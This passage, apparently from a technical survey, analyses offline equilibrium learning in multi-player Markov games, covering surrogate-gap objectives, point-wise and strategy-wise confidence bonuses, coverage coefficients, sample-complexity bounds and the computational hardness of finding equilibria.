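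At (a1, b2), player 1 might get 1 by switching to a2, since the data don't cover (a2, b2), and player 2 might get 0.65 by switching to b1. Staying at (a1, b2) may give each player only 0.20, so the surrogate gap is 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. The gap at (a2, b1) is the same, with the players' roles swapped. At (a2, b2), each player's payoff could be as low as 0 or as high as 1, so the surrogate gap is 2, the largest possible value in a one-round game with two players.

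Mixed strategies don't help in this game. The surrogate gap falls whenever player 1 shifts probability to a1 or player 2 shifts it to b1, so the algorithm returns (a1, b1).

A planner who treated the optimistic payoffs as the true ones would find two equilibria in pure strategies, (a1, b1) with a payoff of 0.65 and (a2, b2) with a payoff of 1. The planner may well choose (a2, b2), which has no data. If its true payoff is 0, each player could gain 0.3 by switching alone, and the equilibrium gap is 0.60. Minimising the surrogate gap avoids this mistake because it uses the optimistic payoffs for deviations but values the candidate itself at its pessimistic payoff.

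The 0.20 for (a1, b1) is also larger than necessary. According to the intervals, (a1, b1) pays at least 0.55 and a player who switches gets at most 0.40, so (a1, b1) is an exact equilibrium. The formula still gives 0.20 because it uses the upper end of the interval for (a1, b1) as the value of the best response and the lower end as the value of the candidate, although both describe the same cell. The surrogate gap is therefore at least the sum, over the players, of the widths of the candidate's own intervals. It shrinks as records accumulate but reaches zero only in the limit.

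### When a deviation is missing from the data

Now suppose we delete the 240 records of (a2, b1) and that its true payoff is 1. Player 1 could then gain 0.4 by switching from a1 to a2 while player 2 stays at b1, so (a1, b1) is no longer an equilibrium. Its true gap is 0.4, and all of it comes from player 1.

If a learner is pessimistic about deviations as well as about the candidate, it assigns the missing cell a value of 0. Player 1's best response then appears to be a1, with the candidate's payoff of 0.55, and the learner certifies (a1, b1) with a gap of 0. Any value up to 0.55 for the missing cell would produce the same wrong certificate.

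A learner who is optimistic about deviations values the missing cell at 1. With the same bonuses, player 1's part of the surrogate gap is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Player 2's part is still 0.10, so the total is 0.55, which is above the true gap of 0.4. Any value below 0.45 could underestimate player 1's part of the true gap, because the intervals allow payoffs of 1 at (a2, b1) and 0.55 at (a1, b1).

The algorithm still returns (a1, b1) here, since every other joint strategy has a larger surrogate gap. The optimistic bonus gives the learner better information about how bad this choice might be, but doesn't improve the choice. No method could give a stronger guarantee, because the data don't cover a relevant deviation.

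The bonus can change the choice when the data cover another equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has a third action, a3, and the data now have the following averages, with intervals of ±0.05 for (a1, b1) and ±0.10 for the other recorded cells.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a2 | no records (true payoff 1) | 0.2 |
| a3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With pessimistic payoffs everywhere, (a1, b1) and (a3, b2) both look like exact equilibria, and a learner who prefers higher payoffs chooses (a1, b1), whose true gap is 0.4. The surrogate gap is 0.55 for (a1, b1) and 0.40 for (a3, b2), which is smaller because the data include every unilateral deviation from (a3, b2). Of the six pairs of single actions, (a3, b2) has the smallest surrogate gap, and it is an exact equilibrium if the averages are right.

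This caution can make the method pass over a better equilibrium. In the original example, the true payoff at (a2, b2) might be 1. Both players would then earn 1 there instead of 0.6, and neither could gain by leaving, but with no records the surrogate gap stays at 2.

More data would not necessarily fix this. Suppose the dataset had 240 records of (a2, b2) with an average of 0.8. Its surrogate gap would be about 0.40, compared with 0.20 for (a1, b1), so the algorithm would still return (a1, b1), with its payoff of 0.6. The objective measures only how much a player might gain by deviating alone, so between two equilibria the algorithm picks the one with the narrower intervals, even if every player earns less there. A learner who cares about total reward could set a limit on the surrogate gap and choose the joint strategy with the highest pessimistic payoff within it. With a limit of 0.40 or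 slightly more, the learner would pick (a2, b2).

### Was this the first use of optimism offline?

Cui and Du still claimed to be the first to use optimism in an offline algorithm in the NeurIPS version of their paper. That claim is not true if taken literally.

The clearest counterexample, *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), appeared about a month earlier. It studied a seller who learns from a fixed dataset how to serve several agents over several rounds and what to charge them. Prices follow the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which gives the agents no reason to misreport what something is worth to them. The seller adopts the strategy with the highest total reported reward. Each agent then pays the most the other participants could get if the seller ignored this agent, minus what those participants get under the chosen strategy.

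Suppose the others could get an estimated 0.7 and do get an estimated 0.4, each with an error of up to 0.1, so the estimated price is 0.3. If the seller uses the optimistic value for what the others could get and the pessimistic value for what they do get, the price is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The reverse combination gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Uncertainty in the data costs the agent money if the price is too high and the seller money if it is too low, so Lyu and colleagues leave the choice to whoever designs the mechanism.

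The high price has the same form as one player's part of the surrogate gap, an optimistic maximum minus a pessimistic value. Lyu and colleagues call including optimism "crucial" and contrast it with the purely pessimistic approach of earlier offline work. Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, but it is not a Markov game because only the seller takes actions.

Other precedents are less direct. The upper table in PNVI is already optimistic about player 1's deviations, and so is the one Zhong and colleagues used in February 2022. They present their algorithm as pessimistic but call the estimated values "optimistic" in a lemma in their proof.

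Xiao and colleagues analysed the UCB rule on fixed bandit data in 2021. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020) derived upper and lower bounds on a strategy's value from fixed data.

Still, none of this work on fixed data computes a separate optimistic best-response value for every player and uses it to choose among joint strategies of a general-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of upper bounds could provide both one player's optimistic value of deviating and the other's pessimistic value of staying. With general rewards, the learner has to calculate these two values separately.

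### The cost of the search

Evaluating one candidate takes little computation, even in a game with ten players, ten actions each and ten billion joint actions. All unseen joint actions in a state have the same value, 0 in one calculation and H in the other, and their total probability is one minus that of the recorded ones. The learner therefore only has to go through the recorded joint actions in each state, whose total number cannot exceed the number of records.

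Finding the best candidate takes the most computation, because in the worst case Cui and Du's algorithm has to check every joint strategy. Suppose each of the ten players may use any mixed strategy whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. Each player then has 92,378 strategies, and a single state has about 4.5 × 10⁴⁹ joint strategies.

No fast method is likely to minimise the surrogate gap in every game. With unlimited records of every cell, the bonuses vanish and the surrogate gap equals the true gap, so minimising it means finding a Nash equilibrium of a known game, which is PPAD-hard.

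PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed". According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), it is roughly the class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. The label "NP-complete" does not fit because it applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, but nobody has proved that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

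Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), two groups independently extended the result to three players, but their proofs did not cover two-player games. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. The problem remains PPAD-hard even if every payoff is 0 or 1 (*The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, 2026).

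A learner with limited data needs only an approximate minimum, but finding one can still be hard. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states that, for two players with n actions each, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when ε is as large as one over a polynomial in n. An offline learner's statistical error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of records. If N is a power of n, making the search as accurate as the data puts ε in this hard range.

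For an error that does not shrink with n, an algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. In 2016 Rubinstein proved that no algorithm can be much faster when this error is sufficiently small, assuming that problems in PPAD need nearly exponential time. That assumption is closely related to the exponential time hypothesis, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an October 2026 OpenAI preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Rubinstein's lower bound is therefore less well supported than it was. The PPAD-completeness results do not use the hypothesis.

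Polynomial-time algorithms are still far from the accuracy that learning requires. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced the error guaranteed in polynomial time for two-player games from 1/3 to about 0.3095. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each player might still gain almost a third of the payoff range by deviating. The algorithm also assumes the payoffs are known, and the surrogate gap uses two different payoff tables for each player.

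Some special cases are easy. In a one-round zero-sum game with point-wise bonuses, let U and L be the averages of the upper and lower tables. The surrogate gap is then

Surr(μ, ν) = [ max over a of U(a, ν) − min over b of L(μ, b) ] + [ U(μ, ν) − L(μ, ν) ]

The last bracket is the width of the candidate's own interval. The true gap doesn't depend on the candidate's own value in a zero-sum game, so the learner can drop this bracket and still have an upper bound. Of the two remaining terms, one depends only on ν and the other only on μ. The learner can minimise each with a linear program, which gives PNVI. In a general-sum game the candidate's value does not cancel, so the learner has to choose all the players' strategies jointly.

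The search is also manageable when the learner has a short list of candidates, such as a thousand joint strategies from earlier training runs. The algorithm can compute the surrogate gap of each candidate and return the one with the smallest gap. The surrogate gap still bounds the true gap because each player may deviate to any strategy, not only those on the list. But if every candidate is far from an equilibrium, the one returned will be too.

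A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, and for a one-round game with point-wise bonuses the search becomes a linear program. The learner chooses a probability for each joint action, and the surrogate gap is a maximum of linear functions of those probabilities minus another linear function. Requiring players to act independently would break this linearity, because each joint probability would then be a product of the players' own probabilities. With ten players and ten actions each, however, the program would have ten billion variables. Cui and Du left open the design of efficient algorithms for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum Markov games.

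## How many samples: players, actions and the shape of the data, 2022

The bound on the number of records PNVI needs grows with the product A_1A_2 of the two players' numbers of actions. Two papers from June 2022 replaced this product with a sum. Cui and Du used a new kind of bonus that works for any number of players. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary point-wise bonuses for two-player zero-sum games.

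### Errors that partly cancel

Suppose a strategy spreads its probability evenly over k joint actions, and the dataset has N/k records of each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimate for each joint action can be off by √(k/N). A point-wise bonus allows for an error of this size in the same direction for every joint action, so its average over the strategy is also √(k/N). But some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The strategy's estimated value is the average of all N records, and its error is only about 1/√N.

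The same reasoning works for any joint strategy π. In a one-round game, its estimated value is the sum over joint actions of π(a) times the average reward recorded there, so each record of a enters the estimate with weight π(a)/n(a). Hoeffding's inequality for weighted sums limits the error to a multiple of the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The n(a) records of a contribute π(a)²/n(a) to that sum. This gives two possible bonuses:

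point-wise: Σ_a π(a) √( ι / n(a) )

strategy-wise: √( ι log M × Σ_a π(a)² / n(a) )

Both sums run over the recorded joint actions, and ι is a logarithmic term. M is the covering number, which accounts for the search over many strategies. In a Markov game, both bonuses have an extra factor of H, and the strategy-wise bonus for general-sum games also has S under the square root.

Without log M, the strategy-wise bonus would never exceed the point-wise bonus, because the square root of a sum of squares is at most the sum of the terms. When both players of a 10-by-10 game play uniformly and every cell has n records, the point-wise bonus is √(ι/n) and the strategy-wise bonus without log M is a tenth of that. In an A_1-by-A_2 game under the same conditions, it is smaller by a factor of √(A_1A_2).

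### The covering number

The weighted form of Hoeffding's inequality applies to one strategy chosen in advance, but the intervals must hold for infinitely many candidates at once. Cui and Du therefore use a finite grid of strategies for each player, state and step, chosen so that every possible strategy is within a small distance ε of one in the grid. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. M is the product of the grid sizes over the players, summed over states and steps. A union bound over the grids puts log M into the bonus, and strategies between grid points add only a negligible error.

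A player with A_j actions needs at most (3A_j/ε)^A_j grid points, so

log M ≤ Σ_j A_j log(3A_j/ε) + log(SH)

The logarithm turns the product over players into a sum. The logarithm of 4.5 × 10⁴⁹, the number of joint strategies in the earlier example with ten players, is only 114. This calculation requires the players to choose independently, so that A_1 + … + A_m probabilities determine the joint strategy. A general correlated strategy has a separate probability for each joint action, so with a grid over those probabilities, the logarithm of the grid's size would grow with the product of the players' action counts.

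For the 10-by-10 game, log M is about A_1 + A_2 = 20 if we ignore the factor log(3A_j/ε). This makes the strategy-wise bonus √20 ≈ 4.5 times larger, so the saving for uniform play shrinks from 10 to √(A_1A_2/(A_1 + A_2)) ≈ 2.2. A pure strategy has no such saving, so its strategy-wise bonus is 4.5 times larger than its point-wise one.

The ignored factor is also sizable. Cui and Du use a very fine grid, with ε proportional to 1/N². With 240 records in each of the 100 cells, log(3A_j/ε) is about 27 and the bound on log M is about 550, so the strategy-wise bonus is more than twice the point-wise one even for uniform play. The strategy-wise bonus has the advantage in larger games. If five players with ten actions each play uniformly and every joint action has 240 records, it is nearly seven times smaller than the point-wise bonus, including the logarithms.

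Prior knowledge can also reduce the covering number. If the learner considers only a finite list Π of joint strategies, log M is at most m log|Π| + log(SH), whatever the number of actions. For five players and a list of a thousand strategies, the first term is about 35. The guarantee is then relative to the best strategy on the list, so the list has to contain something close to an equilibrium. A zero-sum game in which the players take turns always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the learner can search only pure strategies, which removes the factor A_1 + A_2 from the bound.

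### SBMM

With the other players' strategies fixed, the strategy-wise bonus is a weighted Euclidean norm of the player's own action probabilities, so it is convex. This makes the optimistic best response a single action, and it also gives a pessimistic player a reason to mix. Suppose player 1 has two actions with the same estimated payoff and the same number of records. If the bonus for either action alone is b, the bonus for an even mixture is b/√2, so the mixture has the higher pessimistic value. A point-wise bonus would be b for each action and for the mixture.

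Cui and Du's algorithm for zero-sum games, SBMM (strategy-wise bonus with maximin optimisation), works backwards from the last step. In each state, player 1 takes the strategy μ that maximises

min over b of [ average of Q_low(s, a, b) under μ − bonus(s, μ, b) ]

and player 2 takes the strategy ν that minimises

max over a of [ average of Q_up(s, a, b) under ν + bonus(s, a, ν) ]

PNVI can solve a matrix game in each state because the point-wise bonus assigns one number to each cell. The strategy-wise bonus depends on the whole strategy, so the order of the maximum and the minimum matters and the pessimistic game may not have an equilibrium. The proof still works because it uses only the fact that player 1's chosen strategy guarantees at least as high a pessimistic value as the true equilibrium strategy would.

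The computation is still easy. For each reply b, the expression in brackets is concave in μ, and the minimum of concave functions is concave, so gradient ascent finds the maximum. Solving each state's problem to within 1/√N adds at most 2H/√N to the gap, which is smaller than the statistical error.

### The same sum with a point-wise bonus

The product A_1A_2 in PNVI's bound comes from the proof. The bound contains the average bonus when player 1 follows the equilibrium strategy μ* and player 2 follows ν′, an equilibrium strategy of the lower table. Both strategies may be mixed, so the average can include all A_1A_2 cells.

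Yan and colleagues replaced ν′ with ν_0, player 2's best single-action reply to μ* in the lower table. The chain of inequalities for PNVI still holds, because L(μ*, ν_0) is the payoff that μ* guarantees in the lower table, and μ̂ guarantees at least as much there. So in a one-round game μ̂ guarantees player 1 at least V* − 2β(μ*, ν_0). Since ν_0 is a single action, the average bonus runs over at most A_1 cells, and the sum of √d over those cells is at most √A_1 instead of √(A_1A_2). The same argument gives √A_2 for player 2's half of the gap, and the two add up to at most √(2(A_1 + A_2)).

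The argument applies to PNVI without changing the algorithm. In Markov games it works state by state, so PNVI also has a bound with A_1 + A_2. Cui and Du had asked in their zero-sum paper whether the product could be removed, and using a different step in the proof removes it. The strategy-wise bonus is therefore one way to reach the sum in two-player zero-sum games, but not a necessary one.

Yan and colleagues' own algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, improves other parts of the bound. It applies to games that never end, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. It computes a lower and an upper table with variance-based bonuses, solves the matrix game in each state and repeats until the values settle. With γ = 0.9 and a million records, this takes about 150 rounds.

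Yan and colleagues reuse all the records in each round instead of splitting the data as PNVI does. They use a leave-one-out argument, which compares the computed values with values that do not depend on the records in question. Their guarantee holds for every target accuracy, whereas the sharper version of PNVI needs at least about CSA_1A_2H⁴ recorded plays for its bound to apply.

They also proved that, over a wide range of accuracies and data conditions, no method can reduce the number of records needed by more than logarithmic factors. To prove this lower bound, they built a family of games, each identified by a string of bits whose length is the larger of A_1 and A_2, and picked the string at random. With too few records, a learner gets too many bits wrong to find a good strategy. The usual methods for such proofs were hard to apply because a game can have several equilibria and the error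 is measured by the duality gap.

The trick with ν_0 does not solve the problem in general-sum games, because the surrogate gap contains the width of the candidate's own interval. At a mixed equilibrium all the players mix at once, so a point-wise bonus averages over as many as A_1 × … × A_m cells. In a zero-sum game the candidate's own value cancels, so the proof does not need the width term.

### The bounds side by side

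The bounds in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of recorded plays of H steps, except for VI-LCB-Game, where it is the number of single transitions. C′ is Yan and colleagues' modified version of the unilateral coefficient.

| Method | Games | Gap at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| PNVI, Hoeffding bonus | zero-sum | √(C S A_1A_2 H⁵ / N) |
| PNVI, variance-based bonus | zero-sum | √(C S A_1A_2 H³ / N) |
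| SBMM | zero-sum | √(C S (A_1 + A_2) H⁴ / N) |
| VI-LCB-Game | zero-sum, discounted | √(C′ S (A_1 + A_2) / ((1 − γ)³ N)) |
| Surrogate gap, strategy-wise bonus | general-sum, m players | m √(C S² (A_1 + … + A_m) H⁴ / N) |

For five players with ten actions each, the action factor in the last row is 50, compared with 100,000 for a point-wise bonus. Cui and Du suspect that a variance-based bonus would remove the extra factor of H from SBMM's bound.

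The factor m in the last row appears in Cui and Du's theorem for general-sum games but not in their corollary, although it is neither constant nor logarithmic. The number of records needed for a given gap grows with the square of the bound, so with five players the corollary understates it by a factor of 25. The factor m arises because Cui and Du define the gap as a sum over players. If the learner instead minimised the largest of the players' terms in the surrogate gap, the same proof could bound Gap_max without this factor.

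The logarithmic factor ι also depends on the number of players m, because it contains the logarithm of A_1 × … × A_m, which grows in proportion to m. If every player has A actions, the number of records needed for a given gap in the sum grows roughly like m⁴AC. This is faster than the corollary's apparent linear growth in m, but still far from exponential.

### How small C can be

The bounds also contain C, which itself depends on the number of actions. In a one-round game, take an equilibrium π* and a data distribution ρ with coefficient C. Player j could deviate to any action a_j while the others follow π*, so for every joint action

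ρ(a_j, a_−j) ≥ π*_−j(a_−j) / C

Adding this up over all joint actions gives 1 on the left and A_j/C on the right. This holds for every player j, so C is at least the largest A_j. Yan and colleagues state this lower bound for two players.

A collector who knows the equilibrium π* can keep C to at most A_1 + … + A_m, the sum of the action counts. For each record, the collector selects player j with probability A_j/(A_1 + … + A_m), and that player chooses an action uniformly at random while the others follow π*. Whichever player j deviates, every joint action then has probability at least π*_−j(a_−j)/(A_1 + … + A_m), which gives the bound.

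For five players with ten actions each, the best possible C lies between 10 and 50. It is 10 if every player mixes uniformly at equilibrium. If the equilibrium is pure, it is 46, which counts the equilibrium action profile and the 45 unilateral deviations from it.

C can be far larger with ordinary data. If the players in the data chose actions uniformly at random and the equilibrium is pure, each relevant cell has probability 1/100,000 and C is 100,000. With ten players, C is ten billion. For such data, C grows exponentially with the number of players, even though the strategy-wise bonus removed that growth from the other factor.

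The players can avoid this without following an exact procedure. Suppose each of the five plays the equilibrium action 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten actions at random. A cell in which one player deviates then has probability 0.02 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.009, which gives a C of about 111. The data are much better when players mostly stay at the equilibrium and experiment occasionally than when they experiment constantly.

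### Counting actions twice

Since C is at least as large as the biggest action count, a bound proportional to C(A_1 + A_2) partly counts the actions twice. Yan and colleagues' coefficient C′ corrects for this by replacing each probability d(s, a, b) in the definition of C with the smaller of d(s, a, b) and 1/(S(A_1 + A_2)). The change makes a large difference for pure equilibria, though they describe it as a slight relaxation. The table shows the factor that multiplies 1/ε² in the number of records for a one-round 10-by-10 game, leaving out constants and logarithms.

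| Equilibrium and data | C | C A_1A_2 | C(A_1 + A_2) | C′(A_1 + A_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, records spread over its row and column | 19 | 1,900 | 380 | 19 |
| Pure, records spread over all cells | 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Uniform mixture, records spread over all cells | 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

In the first row, the bound depends only on the error of one cell, which holds one in 19 records, so the correct value is 19 and 380 is twenty times too large. When the records cover all cells evenly, the last column gives 100, the number of cells. This agrees with a separate result of Cui and Du for data that cover every cell. For such data, the gap of PNVI is at most of order √(H³/(N d_min)), where d_min is the smallest probability of any cell in the data, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

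### Joint actions without records

A small C does not guarantee that a small dataset is enough. Cui and Du's general-sum theorem first uses an empirical coefficient, which compares the deviations with the proportions in the actual dataset and is infinite if any relevant cell is missing. To replace it with C, they require

N ≥ 8 log(S A_1⋯A_m H/δ) / p_min

where p_min is the smallest positive probability of any cell in the data. When five players mix uniformly over ten actions, both at equilibrium and in the data, C is only 10 but p_min is 1/100,000. With δ = 0.05, the condition asks for more than 11 million records even in a one-round game.

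The constant is probably larger than necessary, but unrecorded joint actions are still a problem. The strategy-wise bonus covers only the joint actions in the data, and the algorithm assumes the worst about all others. After 100,000 random records, about 37% of the joint actions still have none, and their probability counts in full towards the width of every interval. Seeing all of them takes about 1.2 million records. The strategy-wise bonus shows its advantage only after that, when the remaining error shrinks like √(500/N), compared with √(100,000/N) for a point-wise bonus.

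Two-player zero-sum games avoid this requirement. If player 2 deviates to a single action against a mixed strategy of player 1, play reaches at most A_1 cells in each state, so the probability of reaching an unseen cell is at most about CSA_1/N, up to logarithms. With more players, those who do not deviate may together mix over exponentially many joint actions.

### Rubinstein's exponential lower bound

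A bound that grows only polynomially with the number of players seems to contradict a known result. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of an m-player game can require exponentially many payoff lookups in m, even for a constant error. This is a lower bound on lookups, so it holds however much computing time the learner has.

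According to *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), Babichenko first proved an exponential bound for a stricter notion of approximate equilibrium. Chen, Cheng and Tang then proved a slightly weaker bound, with an exponent of order m/log m, for the ordinary notion. Rubinstein's bound holds even if the learner may leave a constant fraction of the players with large gains from deviating. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that when each player has two actions and knows only their own payoffs, the players must exchange exponentially many bits to find an approximate equilibrium.

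Cui and Du answer that their assumptions about the dataset "provide additional information about the NE", the Nash equilibrium. This is easiest to see without noise, when one record reveals a payoff exactly. Suppose a procedure could look up a modest number of payoffs in any game and always include an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, even without knowing which recorded cells form the equilibrium. A learner with unlimited computing time could then minimise the surrogate gap on those records and obtain an approximate equilibrium, which Rubinstein's theorem rules out. So no such procedure exists, and in some games nobody can collect a small dataset with good unilateral coverage by looking up payoffs alone. Collecting one requires some existing information about where an equilibrium lies, for example from players who have settled near one.

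## Beyond counting: confidence intervals for large games, 2023 to 2026

The strategy-wise bonus still depends on the number of records in each cell. If the state of a game is a camera image, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. The linear method of Zhong and colleagues requires known features in which the rewards and transitions are linear. In February 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced BCEL (Bellman-consistent equilibrium learning), an algorithm that works with general classes of functions. It keeps every value prediction that fits the data and uses the highest and lowest of them as the optimistic and pessimistic values.

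### Value predictions that fit the records

The learner starts with a list of joint strategies and a list F of functions. Each function f is a guess at one player's total future reward: f(s, a) is the predicted total if the players choose joint action a in state s and follow a given strategy π from then on. The games never end and have a discount factor γ, as in Yan and colleagues' setting. The correct function for π is the only one that satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere:

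f(s, a) = mean reward + γ × average of f(s′, π) over next states s′

Here f(s′, π) is the average prediction in state s′ when the players follow π. Each record contains a reward and a next state, so the learner can test a guess one step at a time, even if the players in the data never followed π.

The obvious test is the squared difference between f(s, a) and the recorded r + γf(s′, π), but chance affects this difference too. Suppose a joint action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The correct prediction is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. A prediction of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.29. BCEL removes the part due to chance by subtracting the smallest error that any function f′ in F achieves on the same targets:

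E(f, π) = mean of (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² − min over f′ of mean of (f′(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))²

This leaves 0 for the correct prediction and 0.04 for the other. The learner keeps every function with E(f, π) ≤ β, where, if F contains the correct functions,

β = 80 V_max² log(|F| |Π_ext| / δ) / n

V_max is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of records, and |Π_ext| is the number of joint strategies on the list and all deviations from them. The optimistic value V_up(π) is the highest value that any remaining function predicts for the initial state, and the pessimistic value V_low(π) is the lowest. Earlier methods add a bonus at every state as they work backward to the start, whereas BCEL takes the two extremes only once, at the initial state.

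Counts reappear when F is large enough to contain every possible payoff table. In a one-round game, E(f, π) is then the average squared difference between f and the recorded means, weighted by each cell's share of the records. Before the cap on payoffs, the highest prediction that passes the test is

V_up(π) = estimated value of π + √( nβ × Σ_a π(a)² / n(a) )

This is Cui and Du's strategy-wise bonus with a different logarithmic factor.

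A smaller class F lets the learner predict payoffs in cells that have no records, as shared features do in linear games. In the earlier two-by-two game with additive payoffs, the squared error in the unseen cell is at most nine times the mean squared error in the other three. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by this kind of error ratio, so their coefficient is at most 9 here. The unilateral coefficient C, however, would be infinite for any strategy that uses the unseen cell.

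F must contain a function close to the correct one, or the interval can miss the true value. F must also contain a good approximation to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every f in F. Otherwise the subtraction removes too much and wrong functions pass the test, which widens the interval but does not invalidate it.

### The estimated gap and its guarantee

For each joint strategy π on the list, BCEL computes

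Est(π) = max over players i of [ max over responses π′ of V_up,i(π′) − V_low,i(π) ]

and returns the strategy with the smallest result. This is the surrogate gap with the largest of the players' terms in place of their sum. The same formula covers Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which differ only in the candidates and responses they allow. Candidates may use a shared signal except in the Nash case. A response replaces one player's strategy with another on the list or, for correlated equilibria, changes the recommended actions by a fixed rule.

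The estimated gap bounds only what players could gain from responses on the learner's list. If the list omits a profitable response, the true gap can be larger.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the output π̂ satisfies the following bound for every π on the list:

Gap_max(π̂) ≤ Gap_max(π) + max over i of min over π̃ of [ Δ_i(π) + Δ_i(π̃) + subopt_i(π̃) ]

An additional term, 4√ε_F/(1 − γ), allows for an error ε_F in the function class. Δ_i(π) is the width of player i's interval for π, which is small if the data cover π well. π̃ is any response by player i to the other players' part of π, and Δ_i(π̃) is the width of its interval. The last term, subopt_i(π̃), is the highest optimistic value of any response minus the optimistic value of π̃.

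If π is an equilibrium, Gap_max(π) is zero. Choosing π̃ to be the optimistic best response makes subopt_i zero as well, so the data need to cover only the equilibrium and one response per player. Cui and Du's proof for the surrogate gap already contained the width of this one response, but they replaced it with the worst case over all deviations to state their result in terms of C.

If the optimistic best response has few records, another response may give a better bound. Suppose player i's equilibrium action has the interval [0.55, 0.65] and a rarely recorded alternative has [0.20, 0.70]. The alternative is the optimistic best response, and its width gives a bound of 0.50. Choosing the equilibrium action as π̃ instead gives a bound of 0.15, which is its width of 0.10 plus the 0.05 by which its upper limit falls below the alternative's.

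The sum Δ_i(π̃) + subopt_i(π̃) always equals the highest optimistic value of any response minus the pessimistic value of π̃. It is therefore smallest when π̃ is the response with the highest pessimistic value, which is the one an LCB rule would pick. In the example, the sum is again 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. We need enough data to estimate what the best deviation would earn, but not every deviation.

This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the proof that unilateral coverage is necessary. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) states without qualification that learning a Nash equilibrium offline requires unilateral coverage, but Cui and Du proved this only for the worst case. In the first of their two games with an unseen cell, player 1 earns 0.25 at the equilibrium and could earn anything from 0 to 1 by deviating to the unseen cell. The difference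 between the highest possible deviation payoff and the equilibrium payoff is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, which is consistent with their proof. In the earlier example where player 1 already earns the maximum payoff, the difference is zero, so the theorem requires no data on player 1's deviations.

### Ruling out deviations with few records

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with a zero-sum game:

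| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 picks the row and wants a high payoff, as in Cui and Du's games. (Zhang and colleagues swap the two roles in their text, but then (a1, b1) would not be an equilibrium.) A share p1 of the records is in the equilibrium cell (a1, b1), and a much smaller share p2 is in each of the four cells reachable by a unilateral deviation. The remaining records are spread evenly over the other four cells.

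The bound based on unilateral coverage requires about 1/(p2 ε²) records for a gap of ε, because it relies on estimating every deviation to accuracy ε. The new bound requires about max(1/p2, 1/(p1 ε²)) records. Every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25, so a rough estimate is enough to rule it out, and the optimistic best response is then the equilibrium action.

With p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the number of records required falls from 10 million to 20,000. If ε is 0.1 instead, it falls from 100,000 to 1,000, and in that case ruling out the deviations takes more records than estimating the equilibrium payoff.

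These figures omit constants. With Hoeffding's bonus for nine cells and δ = 0.05, reaching an estimated gap of 0.01 takes about 118,000 records of (a1, b1), or 235,000 records in total. Estimating the deviations just as accurately would take about 118 million records.

Even 235,000 records is more than this game needs. After about 210,000, each deviation has about 210 records, and its optimistic value is below the pessimistic value of staying. These bounds establish that (a1, b1) is an exact equilibrium, so a smaller ε requires no more data. The term 1/(p1 ε²) arises because the estimated gap, like the surrogate gap, is at least the width of the candidate's own interval.

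Ruling out a deviation that lowers a player's payoff by D takes on the order of 1/D² records of it, so the method saves little data when D is close to ε. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff, so no amount of data can rule any of them out.

### Many players

If F contains every possible table of values, the logarithm of |F| grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, which is a problem when there are many players. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave a version, called V-type, that predicts only the value of each state, so it needs just one number per state however many players there are.

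This version evaluates a strategy π from records of other play by giving each record the weight π(a | s)/d(a | s), where d(a | s) is the probability that the data collectors chose joint action a in state s. The learner has to know these probabilities, unlike in Cui and Du's method. If each of five players chose uniformly among ten actions and π always plays one joint action, about one record in 100,000 gets a weight of 100,000 and the others get zero.

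The resulting bound grows with √(C_A C_S), where C_A is the largest of these weights and C_S measures how well the data cover the states. In a game with finitely many states, the bound has the same 1/√n rate as Cui and Du's for general-sum games. It is smaller by a factor of √S and larger by a factor of √H after a standard translation between the two settings. The printed corollary uses the largest weight for the equilibrium alone, which is 2 in the 3-by-3 example. But the intervals for deviations depend on the deviations' own weights, which reach 1,000 in that example, so the bound should include the largest of those.

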